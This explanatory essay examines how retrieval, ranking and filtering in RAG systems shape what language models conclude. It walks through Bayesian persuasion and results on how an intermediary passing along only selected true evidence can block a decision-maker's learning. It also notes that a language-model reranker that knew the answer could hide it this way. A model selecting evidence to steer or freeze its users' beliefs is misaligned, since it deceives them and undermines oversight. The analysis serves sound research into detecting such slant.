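# How the selection of retrieved text steers what AI models conclude and do

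## What decides which text a model sees

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software searches a collection of documents, selects a few passages and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. A plain language model answers only from what it stored in its parameters during training. Chatbots with web search use RAG, as do company assistants that answer from internal files. AI agents use similar steps to reach their memory and tools. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Part of its appeal for them was that people can revise the collection without retraining the model, and can inspect the text behind an answer.

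The model has only what the search returns and what it learned in training. If a collection holds fifty good articles on a disputed question and the model receives five, its answer may depend on which five. Even if all five are accurate, together they can give a one-sided view. The search, ranking and filtering steps that choose the articles make up the selection stage. This stage has its own objective, usually some measure of relevance, and optimizing for it can shift what the model concludes or does.

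### One question through the pipeline

A system asked "Should high schools start later in the morning?" might have a million documents to search. Those documents are its corpus, and somebody has already chosen them by deciding which sites to crawl, which publishers to license from, and which files to upload.

Most of the processing happens before anyone asks a question. Software cuts the documents into passages. A neural network called an embedder then turns each passage, once, into a list of numbers called a vector and stores it in an index. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used. They cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each.

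When the question arrives, a companion network turns it into a vector of the same length. The score of a passage is the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

sim(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

The retriever then returns the k passages with the highest scores, the "top-k". In the Karpukhin system, the vectors have 768 entries and k is usually between 20 and 100. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the vectors have two entries, the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the corpus holds three documents, all accurate.

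| Document | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Study: students slept longer after the change | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96 |
| Report: attendance rose after the change | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92 |
| Report: the change raised school bus costs | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.48 + 0.42 = 0.90 |

With k = 2, the model reads about sleep and attendance but not buses, because the bus report scored 0.02 too low to be included. The formula does not account for which side of a debate a text supports.

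The inner product is a fairly crude measure, and Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that more expressive ones exist. They need one that lets them compute every passage vector in advance, because running a large network over millions of passages for every question would be impractical. Unlike older keyword methods, vectors can match text by meaning. Their example is a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage has the word "villain". BM25, the standard keyword method, would struggle to find that passage because it scores passages by the words they share with the query.

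A reranker is a slower model that reads the question and a passage together. Because of its speed, it reorders only the candidate pool, the set of perhaps 50 relevant passages that the retriever returns. Commercial systems use several such stages. In a blog post for the search-software company Vespa, Bratseth quotes the AI search company Perplexity's account of its own pipeline, in which fast keyword and embedding scorers come early and rerankers do the "final sculpting of the result set".

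After retrieval, a filter may determine whether the model sees any of the retrieved text. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, compares retrieval confidence with a threshold that the operator can adjust. The model receives the passages only if confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise, it answers without any retrieved text.

Suppose the software keeps the five highest-ranked passages. It combines them with the question and an instruction, such as to answer only from these documents. This combined text is the model's context, the text available to it as it writes. The person who asked sees an answer, perhaps with a few links, but no sign that a sixth passage was left out.

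### In what sense this is an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a system an "optimizer" if it internally searches a space of possibilities for elements that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A retriever fits this definition, though only in a limited sense. The space is the corpus and the objective is the inner product. For each query, the search finds the maximum or something near it, since large indexes use approximate search to save time.

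Training the embedder is also an optimization, and it happens earlier. It adjusts the embedder's parameters until passages labeled relevant to a question outscore the rest. The 2019 paper counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters. It doesn't count a bottle cap, which holds water in a bottle very well but does no searching itself, because its designer did that. An embedder's parameters resemble the cap in that they are also the result of an earlier search.

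Engineers affect the selection too, by trying several versions of a retriever and keeping the one that does best on some metric. Karpukhin and colleagues also tested a mix of keyword and vector scores, BM25(q, p) + λ · sim(q, p), and set λ to 1.1 based on retrieval accuracy on development data. Their metric, top-k accuracy, is the share of questions for which at least one of the k passages contains the answer. On real Google queries with k = 20, the vector retriever reached 78.4% and BM25 59.1%. This metric suits questions like "Where was the 8th Dalai Lama born?", but one passage containing the answer satisfies it, whatever the other nineteen contain. It is hardly defined for the question about school hours, which has no agreed answer to look for.

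A retrieval system can give a model one-sided context without having a goal for, or any representation of, what the model or the user will come to think. It scores each passage using only the question and the passage, so the context will be one-sided if high-scoring passages tend to favor one position. Some rankings also use data on people's behavior. *The Politics of Search* (Granka, 2010) describes how search engines use clicks and reading time to adjust their results, though these signals measure behavior rather than belief.

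### How much room there is for choice

There are about 8.3 × 10^27 ways to pick 5 documents out of 1,000,000, or roughly 2^93, but nearly all of those sets are irrelevant to any given question. A selection stage that has to return relevant text chooses from a smaller pool of candidates. If that pool holds 50 documents, there are 2,118,760 ways to pick 5, or about 2^21, which is as much freedom as 21 yes-or-no decisions per question.

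Twenty-one decisions are still enough to show a model only one side of a question. Suppose 25 of the 50 documents favor a later start and 25 oppose it. There are 53,130 ways to pick five that all favor it, and as many to pick five that all oppose it. A random draw would be entirely one-sided about one time in twenty. A ranking whose scores happen to correlate with the side a document takes could be one-sided every time, even though every document in the set would pass a relevance check.

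These counts are an upper limit on influence but not evidence of it. A fixed retriever returns one set per query and does not search two million sets for the most persuasive one. Many different sets would lead a model to the same answer, and if all 50 documents agree, no choice among them will change it. The model can also draw on its own knowledge. Lewis and colleagues found that their model still answered 11.8% of questions correctly on one test when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

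The contents of a corpus may affect a model's answers more than the search method does. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, tested three retrieval methods on collections of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. The choice of collection affected the bias of the answers more than the choice of method did. Each document was a single sentence, and many were blunt stereotypes, so the result may not apply to web search.

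### Where a slant comes from

A retrieval system has a slant if the passages it retrieves systematically lean towards one side, source type or group across many queries, whether or not each statement is true. For example, an auditor might ask a system hundreds of questions about school policy and find that the passages keep leaning the same way. The slant could have any of three origins.

The operator may have chosen the text a model sees. AI companies now sign licensing deals with publishers, and The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) lists OpenAI's agreements with the Financial Times, Axel Springer, News Corp and Le Monde, among others. Such deals can affect whose reporting a chatbot can draw on, even if they have no political purpose. Operators also choose filtering rules, which are less visible. Some research makes RAG more robust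 by filtering out contradictory passages, as Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. This suits a question about the corporate tax rate but works badly for one about what small business owners think of tax policy, because the answer should include their disagreements.

Outsiders may have planted the text a model retrieves. In 2010, Granka was already describing an economy of spammers, search-engine optimizers and "Google bombers". More recently, The Next Web reports that propaganda fills "data voids", where a real story has little original coverage, and chatbots then use it as a source. It is unclear how well this works. NPR and the news-rating company NewsGuard tested chatbots on foreign propaganda, and according to the headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign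 propaganda* (2026), the chatbots "did surprisingly well". A spokesperson for the search company DuckDuckGo criticized the test queries as unrepresentative of normal use, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the result in either direction.

A slant can also emerge unintentionally from the training objective, the data or the feedback. The survey *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023) describes one case, called source bias, in which neural retrievers and rerankers may rank machine-written documents above human-written ones. The suggested reason is that machine-written text stays on topic more consistently and is more predictable word by word. *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026), a paper on training compact rerankers, describes a related risk in its own method. The reranker learns partly from an AI judge's verdicts, so it can inherit the judge's preferences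 and may under-rank documents for particular perspectives or user groups.

The origin of a slant affects how it can be corrected. An operator can reverse a decision, and a security team can take down planted pages. With an emergent slant, there is nobody to question and often no bad document to delete. Usman (2026) points out in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* that a ranker can build a one-sided context out of ordinary, relevant items, which leaves a content filter no malicious string to catch.

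### Is the channel unexamined?

Agrawal and colleagues write that RAG rests on an "unexamined assumption" that queries have correct answers and that retrieval should converge on them. Of the 36 RAG benchmarks they surveyed, one tests how well a system brings differing opinions together. Researchers have, however, examined how text is selected.

Scholars were already studying how search engines select pages when web search was young. In *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000), Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically exclude certain sites, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. In 2010 Granka, who worked at both Google and Stanford, looked back on a decade of research into search engines as gatekeepers. She pointed out that with so many pages, somebody or something has to do the gatekeeping. Computer scientists began measuring bias in search results.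 *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) cites a journal article on assessing bias in search engines and a 2020 paper on whether neural rankers intensify gender bias.

The word fits safety evaluation much better. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that most safety evaluations work largely at the level of the model, with isolated prompts and responses. For example, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) recognizes that bias can take the form of selective evidence "even when individual facts are correct", and it scores answers for asymmetric coverage. But it excludes web search because search involves "separate systems for retrieval and source selection".

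*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) points out that if a system can look things up during a memory test, the test measures its ability to search, which is a good reason to test the model alone. It also warns that model-only results will become less informative as companies deploy models with tools. Even research on RAG safety often holds the selection of text fixed. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gives the model its documents directly so that a poor retriever cannot affect the result. This is good practice for the question it studies, but it leaves the retriever untested.

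Testing a model without retrieval can miss unsafe answers that it gives with retrieval. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put more than 5,000 harmful questions to eleven models. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% without retrieval to 9.2% with retrieval, although about 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser got a more mixed result with five open models. When given documents on the topic that lacked the answer, three of the five fell back to roughly their baseline rate or below. Both experiments concern harmful instructions, and neither measures slant.

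Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to everyday use in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They ran 401 prompts from two safety and bias benchmarks through both ChatGPT's website and the programming interface that most evaluators use. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and the website and the programming interface often cited different sources even when their answers agreed.

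Some evaluators have begun to grade the sources as well as the answers. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time, but this combined figure does not show how often the sources were the problem. Usman would go further and have evaluators test the selector whenever they test an agent.

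## How true but selected evidence misleads a reader

Five accurate articles can support a claim even when the full collection is evidence against it. Whether they mislead a reader depends on how the reader thinks the system picked them. A selection effect is a false impression that arises because the cases a reader sees were picked by a rule related to what they show. In principle, the reader can avoid it by taking the rule into account.

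Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new information arrives. For a claim that is either true or false, it takes this form:

odds after = odds before × P(being shown this set | claim true) ÷ P(being shown this set | claim false)

The quantity that matters is the probability of being shown the set, which can be very different from the probability that five documents drawn at random would look like this. To find it, a reader has to consider every collection D that might exist, and ask how often the rule would pick the set S from it:

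P(shown S | claim) = sum over all D of P(D | claim) × P(rule picks S from D)

If the rule picks documents at random, or by something unrelated to the claim, such as file size, the last factor doesn't depend on what the documents conclude, so it cancels out of the ratio. The reader can then take the documents at face value. Otherwise, the reader has to treat the rule as part of the evidence.

### Five documents out of twenty

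Suppose a collection holds 20 documents about a claim, of which 8 favor it and 12 oppose it. Each document independently favors the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The reader starts with even odds that the claim is true. Each favorable document multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each unfavorable one divides them by 1.5.

Someone who reads all 20 ends with odds of 1.5^8 ÷ 1.5^12, or about 0.20, that the claim is true. That is a probability of 0.17, so the claim is probably false.

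Now suppose a system shows only five documents, all favorable. A naive reader treats them as a random draw, multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each one, and reaches about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 0.88. Every document is genuine, and the arithmetic would be correct if the draw were random.

Another reader knows that the system shows five favorable documents whenever the collection has that many, and so learns only that at least five of the 20 are favorable. The chance of that is 99.97% if the claim is true and 94.9% if it is false, a ratio of 1.05, so the probability that the claim is true rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. This reader is not misled, but cannot get to 0.17 without information about the other 15 documents.

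The same five documents would mean more if they came from a smaller collection, where finding five favorable ones is harder.

| Documents in the collection | Probability of the claim, for a reader who knows the rule |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.50 |

On a web-sized corpus, five favorable documents are worth almost nothing if the system was looking for favorable documents.

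Most readers don't know the selection rule. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a reader who doubts the official account of how signals arise should add a second, suspected account and apply Bayes' rule to both. In one of its examples, the sender is truthful with some probability and otherwise strategic, and a strategic sender pretends to be truthful. In the 20-document case, a reader might think there is a 90% chance that the system draws at random and a 10% chance that it cherry-picks. After seeing five favorable documents, this reader would arrive at 0.62, well short of the 0.88 for a reader with no suspicion. Even a 1% suspicion lowers the answer to 0.82.

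Even a slight suspicion of cherry-picking makes five favorable documents much weaker evidence for the claim. A random draw produces five favorable documents only 8% of the time if the claim is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A cherry-picker almost always produces them, so a unanimous set is itself a reason to suspect picking.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) uses the term "selection neglect" for updating on evidence while ignoring where it comes from. In its model, a human judges the claims of a far more capable AI that can always find evidence for its position. Each piece of supporting evidence multiplies the weight the human gives to a false claim by e (about 2.7), and to a true claim by e^(1+λ). Because some truths have little evidence in their favor, λ can be negative, and then each piece of evidence increases the weight of a false claim by a larger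 factor than that of a true one.

### A small tilt is enough

A retriever could also lean slightly to one side, which is less extreme than showing only favorable documents. Suppose 40% of a large collection is favorable, and a favorable document is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as an unfavorable one. The favorable side then has a weight of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and the unfavorable side has 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the reader sees an even split.

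In terms of odds, the rule is simple:

odds among documents shown = tilt × odds in the collection

A reader cannot tell from the retrieved documents alone how skewed the selection is. A skewed selection from a lopsided collection can produce an even split, but so can a neutral selection from an evenly divided one. To distinguish these cases, the reader needs outside information, such as a random sample of the collection.

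When a reader doesn't know about the tilt, reading more documents makes the error worse. If the same claim as before is false and the tilt is 2, about 57% of the documents shown will be favorable. After 100 documents, 57 of them favorable, a naive reader's odds are 1.5^14, or roughly 290 to 1 in favor of the false claim. A reader who knows the tilt expects 57% favorable documents if the claim is false and 75% if it is true. After the same 100 documents, this reader is more than 99.9% sure that the claim is false. So a known tilt does little harm in the long run, at least when the documents are independent.

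*Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do scientific research, suggests one source of such a tilt. It argues that a query phrased around a hypothesis often matches supporting abstracts more closely than records of null results, which may describe methods or failed effects in different words. The paper says its robust claim is qualitative, so the figure of 1.5 is only an illustration.

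### The prosecutor and the judge

Whoever chooses the rule for selecting evidence can still steer a reader who knows the rule and reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. The judge initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and convicts if that rises to at least 0.5. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run and must report the result honestly.

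Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so this investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. A judge who sees an incriminating result therefore puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 and convicts. The judge ends up convicting 60 defendants, despite knowing that only 30 are guilty.

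Sixty percent is also the highest conviction rate any investigation could achieve. The judge's belief in guilt must average 0.3, its starting value, across the possible results, a condition economists call Bayes plausibility. If every conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, the share of convictions can't exceed 0.3/0.5. A sender can arrange a rational reader's beliefs to its advantage but can't shift their average, although it can shift the average for the naive reader in the 20-document example.

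The judge gains nothing from the arrangement, because the verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100, as often as if the judge acquitted everybody.

The result depends on a strong assumption. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), the sender publicly commits to a way of generating signals before learning the state of the world, and the receiver then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An operator who published a ranking rule and could not change it later would come close to meeting this assumption, but commercial ranking rules are usually secret.

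*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that a sender who can run studies in private and publish only the ones it likes can often do just as well. In one example, a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and adopts it only if the probability that it is good reaches 0.75. Suppose the seller runs two studies on average, though the buyer doesn't know the exact number. The paper's formulas then call for a study that is always positive for a good product and positive one time in five for a bad one. A positive result from a single study would imply a probability of 0.83. But the seller shows a positive result if any of the studies produced one, which for a bad product happens a third of the time. The buyer allows for this, arrives at exactly 0.75, and adopts the product.

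So the buyer discounts the study, and the seller responds by running a more convincing one. The theorem requires that the seller can always run at least one study, and that the buyer has some response that the seller never prefers to the outcomes of the persuasion plan. In this example, that response is declining to buy.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) reach a less favorable result for the sender under a stricter requirement on beliefs. The receiver must rule out any state that a disclosed result has ruled out. The sender announces one experiment publicly, as a drug company does when it preregisters a trial, and may then run more in private. These private experiments can reduce the sender's payoff from persuasion when the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many the sender could run and the sender can gain by revealing more after the public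 experiment.

In their example, a receiver can take action 0, 2 or 3, and the sender prefers higher numbers. The receiver chooses 2 when the probability of the good state is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 3 when it is higher. At a probability of 1/2, the sender is tempted to run a second experiment that reveals the state, and to publish the result only if the state is good. A receiver who knows this will be wary when the sender publishes nothing further, so the original plan stops working.

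The prosecutor has no such temptation, because a further investigation can't help. After an incriminating result the judge already convicts, and after an exonerating one the judge knows the defendant is innocent. Dai and colleagues find that the prosecutor can still get the full 60% in at least one equilibrium. They also show that the problem disappears if everyone knows how many extra experiments are possible, because the sender can then run that number of uninformative experiments and publish them all to prove that nothing is hidden.

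### When skepticism forces disclosure

Older work in economics found conditions under which a reader would not be misled. Around 1980, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom showed that if a sender can prove what it knows at no cost, a skeptical enough reader will learn all of it. Economists call this the unraveling result.

In the 20-document example, suppose an advocate for the claim holds all 20 documents and may show as many as it likes. The reader knows that there are 20 and assumes that any missing document is unfavorable. If the advocate shows only five favorable documents, the reader counts 5 for and 15 against, and puts the claim's probability at 0.02. The advocate does better by showing all eight favorable documents, because the reader then counts 8 for and 12 against, and puts the probability at 0.17. The reader would have reached the same conclusion by reading the whole collection, even though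 it has seen none of the unfavorable documents.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether a decision maker also needs competing advocates. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. For a decision maker who lacks that sophistication or information, competition is not generally sufficient. In the example, two opposed advocates might show a naive reader five documents each. The reader would then put the probability at 0.50, although the full collection implies 0.17.

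Retrieval systems often don't meet these conditions. The reader rarely knows how many relevant documents exist or which side the selection favors. A limit on the number of passages also keeps the reader's skepticism from working. If the system can show only five, a collection with five favorable documents looks the same as one with twenty, which is why the informed reader described earlier stopped at 0.51. Finally, unraveling depends on an advocate who responds to suspicion by revealing more, but a ranker returns the same passages whether or not the reader is skeptical.

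### How an intermediary can block learning

Bird and Frug (2025), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, worked out when a reader who keeps receiving true evidence will eventually learn the truth, no matter how an intermediary filters the evidence.

In the basic model, the world is in one of two states, Good or Bad. In each period, an agent privately sees two independent signals, each either g or b. A signal is g with probability θ_G in the Good state and with a lower probability, θ_B, in the Bad state. The agent must pass exactly one of the two signals, unaltered, to a decision maker, so its choice matters only when the signals differ.

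That freedom has limits. An agent that passes on b whenever it can will report g only when both signals read g, which has probability θ². An agent that passes on g whenever it can will report g unless both signals read b, which has probability 1 − (1 − θ)², or 2θ − θ². By mixing the two approaches, the agent can produce any frequency in between. If the range for the Good state overlaps with the range for the Bad state, the agent can produce the same frequency of g in both, and the reports carry no information. The ranges overlap when

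θ_G² ≤ 2θ_B − θ_B²

In the symmetric case, each signal matches the true state with the same probability.

| Probability that a signal is right | Possible share of g reports, Good state | Possible share of g reports, Bad state | Can the agent block learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.04 to 0.36 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.16 to 0.64 | Yes |

The dividing line is a signal accuracy of 1/√2, or about 0.71. If signals are right 80% of the time, the decision maker can learn the state by counting enough reports. If they are right 60% of the time, the agent can make g appear in exactly half of the reports in either state, so the decision maker learns nothing from any number of reports, even though every signal is genuine. To do this, the agent has to favor the misleading signal when it holds one of each kind, passing on g about 29% of the time in the Good state and about 71%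 of the time in the Bad state.

A search system usually has more than two candidates to choose from. Bird and Frug's main example uses only two signals, but the same arithmetic extends to an agent that sees n signals and shows one. The share of g reports can then range from θ^n to 1 − (1 − θ)^n. If each signal is right with probability φ, the agent can block learning when φ^n ≤ 1/2. At φ = 0.8, φ^n is 0.64 for two signals, 0.512 for three and 0.41 for four, so the agent can block learning once it has four signals to choose from.

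| Probability that a signal is right | Smallest number of signals at which an agent showing one can block learning |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 69 |

More accurate signals help the reader, but selecting from a larger pool can cancel the benefit. If the reader sees only one of 50 candidate signals, they are not guaranteed to learn the truth even when each signal is right 98% of the time. These figures assume independent signals and one report per period, so they don't describe any actual search engine.

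Under the general theorem, there is little middle ground between guaranteed learning and nearly unlimited manipulation. The theorem covers any finite number of states and any fixed rule about which reports the agent may make from a given sample. In each state, the agent could produce certain combinations of long-run report frequencies. If no two states have a combination in common, the decision maker learns the truth whatever the agent does. Bird and Frug call this a manipulation-proof law of large numbers. If all the states in some group share more than one combination, the agent can bring about any finite pattern of long-run beliefs about those states that averages out to what the decision maker believed at the start.

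With three states, an agent can sometimes make an extreme state look like a moderate one. Suppose good evidence turns up 20% of the time in a Low state, 50% in a Medium state and 80% in a High state. By selecting what to show, the agent can make the share of good evidence anywhere from 4% to 36% in Low, 25% to 75% in Medium and 64% to 96% in High. The ranges for Low and High don't overlap, but the range for Medium overlaps with both. If the decision maker starts with a probability of 0.8 for Medium and 0.1 for each extreme, the agent can keep the probability of Medium at 0.8 forever, even though it could never make Low look like High.

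What a reader learns also depends on how they use the reports. In another of their examples, an agent draws three numbers, drops one as an outlier and reports the average of the other two. At one setting, the agent can make the long-run average of its reports the same in both states, so a decision maker who looks only at that average can't tell which state is true. But the individual reports still follow different distributions, so a decision maker who looks at how often each value occurs will learn the truth.

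An agent can freeze beliefs for its own benefit. One application in the paper resembles a company seeking an investment-grade credit rating. The company knows whether it is good or bad. It reports favorable signals whenever it can until the rating agency is convinced, then switches to uninformative reports so that the agency never changes its mind. A refined version of this strategy comes arbitrarily close to the upper limit that the prosecutor reached, without any commitment, unless the agency starts out within one favorable report of being convinced.

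### What the intermediary has to know

These results require an agent whose choices depend on the true state. If the agent knows no more than the decision maker, it must treat a mixed pair of signals in the same way in both states. Let α be the probability that it passes on g from a mixed pair. The chance of a g report is then

(1 − α)θ² + α(2θ − θ²)

This expression rises with θ whatever α is, so reports of g are always more common in the Good state, and every report is informative.

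However, an agent can acquire the knowledge it needs. Bird and Frug imagine a bureaucrat who wants to prevent a reform and begins as ignorant as the politician he reports to. Each period he sees two signals and passes one on to the politician, so he gradually comes to know more. If signals are right 60% of the time, he can choose which one to pass on at random for seven periods, by which time he knows enough to stop the politician's learning permanently. Seven signals can take the politician from even odds to a probability of at most 0.945, so a politician who requires 95% confidence will never act.

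An ordinary relevance ranker does not meet this condition, because it applies the same scoring rule whether the claim is true or false. Suppose signals are right 60% of the time and a ranker returns g whenever a g is available. It returns g in 84% of cases in the Good state and 64% in the Bad state. A reader who knows the rule can tell the states apart by counting the g reports. A naive reader in the Bad state, who sees 64 g reports in 100 and takes all 100 at face value, ends up with odds of about 85,000 to 1 in favor of Good.

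For today's rankers, ignorance of the rule is therefore a bigger worry than the theorem. In principle, though, a reranker built on a language model could satisfy the theorem's conditions if the model knew the answer and had a reason to hide it.

### Do people and models allow for selection?

*Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) summarizes earlier experiments in which receivers were not skeptical enough about information that senders had left out. As a result, senders were not pushed into full disclosure, a process called unraveling. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of simulated listener. The credulous kind assumed that speakers wanted to inform. It learned quickly from cooperative speakers but was easily misled by persuasive speakers who told only selected truths. The vigilant kind considered what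 else the speaker could have said. It recovered the truth more accurately but more slowly, which is a drawback when the speaker is cooperative.

No test of language models published in 2025 or 2026 seems to state a selection rule, show the model what the rule picked, and compare the model's answer with the exact Bayesian one, though several recent experiments come close.

The closest experiment uses MixTalk, a game for pairs of language models introduced in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026). The first model plays a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller, and knows 12 or 24 facts about the case. It can state them, distort them or leave them out. The second model can check a few claims and then has to estimate every fact, including the missing ones. The researchers measured "pessimism", which is how far the second model's estimates of the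 missing facts fell below what it would have assumed beforehand.

With 12 facts, pessimism ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 across five models. With 24 facts, it was about zero for Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, even though all the senders left out a larger share of the facts. These three models appear to discount too little, but the experiment has no benchmark for the right amount. The game penalized the sender for stating facts, so some omissions were not meant to mislead. In a variant where the receiver could see whether the sender's statements were true, the sender largely stopped fabricating and left out unfavorable facts instead.

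Newer models can do the necessary arithmetic when they know how the evidence arose. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. The models had to estimate the probability of a hidden fact, which the researchers could calculate exactly. The researchers also tried telling the models to count each source only once, a common precaution against double counting.

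The precautionary instruction increased error when the reports were in fact independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. Following the instruction exactly would produce almost the same error, which implies that their answers had been close to perfect without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when reports were independent, but it did better when the reports from each source were copies of one another. The experiment concerns shared sources and not selection, but it suggests that a blanket instruction to distrust evidence can make a good reasoner worse.

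A model may also fail to notice that the rule for selecting evidence matters. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door to reveal a sheep. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three because the host never reveals the car. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) changes the puzzle so that the contestant wants one special sheep, which the host can't tell apart from the ordinary one. The host reveals the ordinary sheep. This is certain to happen if the contestant picked the special sheep, but happens only half the time if the contestant picked the car, so the contestant should stay. Several models wrongly chose to switch, which is the answer to the original puzzle.

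That puzzle is one of 20 counterintuitive problems. On these, 16 model configurations averaged 59% correct, and the best, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84%. The average on standard textbook exercises was 96%. The puzzle isolates the skill in question, asking how the host came to show this door, although it doesn't involve retrieved documents.

Knowing that a source has a motive may not be enough either. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested six frontier models on agent tasks with an advisor who was sometimes malicious. The models could assess the advisor's intentions accurately when asked, yet they still followed bad advice, which the paper attributes to naive trust. However, the advisors gave harmful recommendations, which is different from selecting among true documents.

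Other studies assume what needs to be tested. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) has language models weigh evidence in prosecution and defense games, and compares their beliefs with a simple Bayesian calculation based on the items presented. The calculation treats the items as independent and ignores who picked them, so a model that matched it perfectly would be a naive reader. Cheng and You measure how well models persuade, using a language model to stand in for a rational receiver.

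The missing test would be easy to run. Shao and colleagues spent $99.45 on all their queries to four commercial models, and their method would need only a different description of where the reports come from. A researcher could describe the 20-document collection to a model, state that the system shows five favorable documents whenever it has them, and then show five. An answer near 0.51 would mean that the model had allowed for the selection, and an answer near 0.88 would mean that it had not. A general warning that the sources are one-sided would not provide a correct answer to compare against, because how much the model should correct depends on the selection rule.

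## Preferences a retriever learns from relevance labels

An embedder can learn an emergent slant from its training examples, because the texts labeled relevant may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to relevance. The best-studied case is source bias, a preference for machine-written text over human-written text with the same meaning. Researchers have reproduced it many times but disagree about its cause.

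### Contrastive training

A training example starts with a query and a passage, called the positive, labeled as relevant to it. The training software adds other passages, called negatives, and treats them as irrelevant. Many embedders learn from MS MARCO, a large public collection of queries with labeled passages.

The embedder scores every passage against the query, using the inner product. A formula called a softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

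P(positive) = e^s(q, positive) ÷ sum of e^s(q, d) over the positive and all the negatives

The loss, known as InfoNCE, is −log P(positive). Each training step adjusts the embedder's parameters to reduce this loss, which raises the positive's score relative to the negatives' scores.

Suppose the positive scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0. The positive's probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If an adjustment raises the positive's score to 3, the probability rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. The loss is the same whatever raised the score. The embedder may have become better at matching the passage to the question, or it may have started to score clean prose higher because the positives happen to be better written.

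What a retriever learns depends heavily on the choice of negatives, the passages it is trained to rank below the relevant ones. In-batch sampling, the method that needs the least computation, reuses the positives of other queries in the same training batch. These are often about unrelated topics and easy to tell apart from the relevant passage, so engineers usually add "hard" negatives, such as passages that BM25 ranks highly but nobody has labeled as relevant. Some of those passages may be relevant, since annotators never looked at most of the collection.

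### How a surface feature gets into the score

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, worked out what an ideal embedder would learn from this procedure. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the score, the loss is lowest when

s(q, d) = log [P(d | positive for q) ÷ P(d | negative for q)] + C(q)

C(q) is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A passage scores highly if passages like it turn up more often among the positives than among the negatives. The ratio splits into one part for the passage's meaning, m, and another for its surface features, a, such as fluency:

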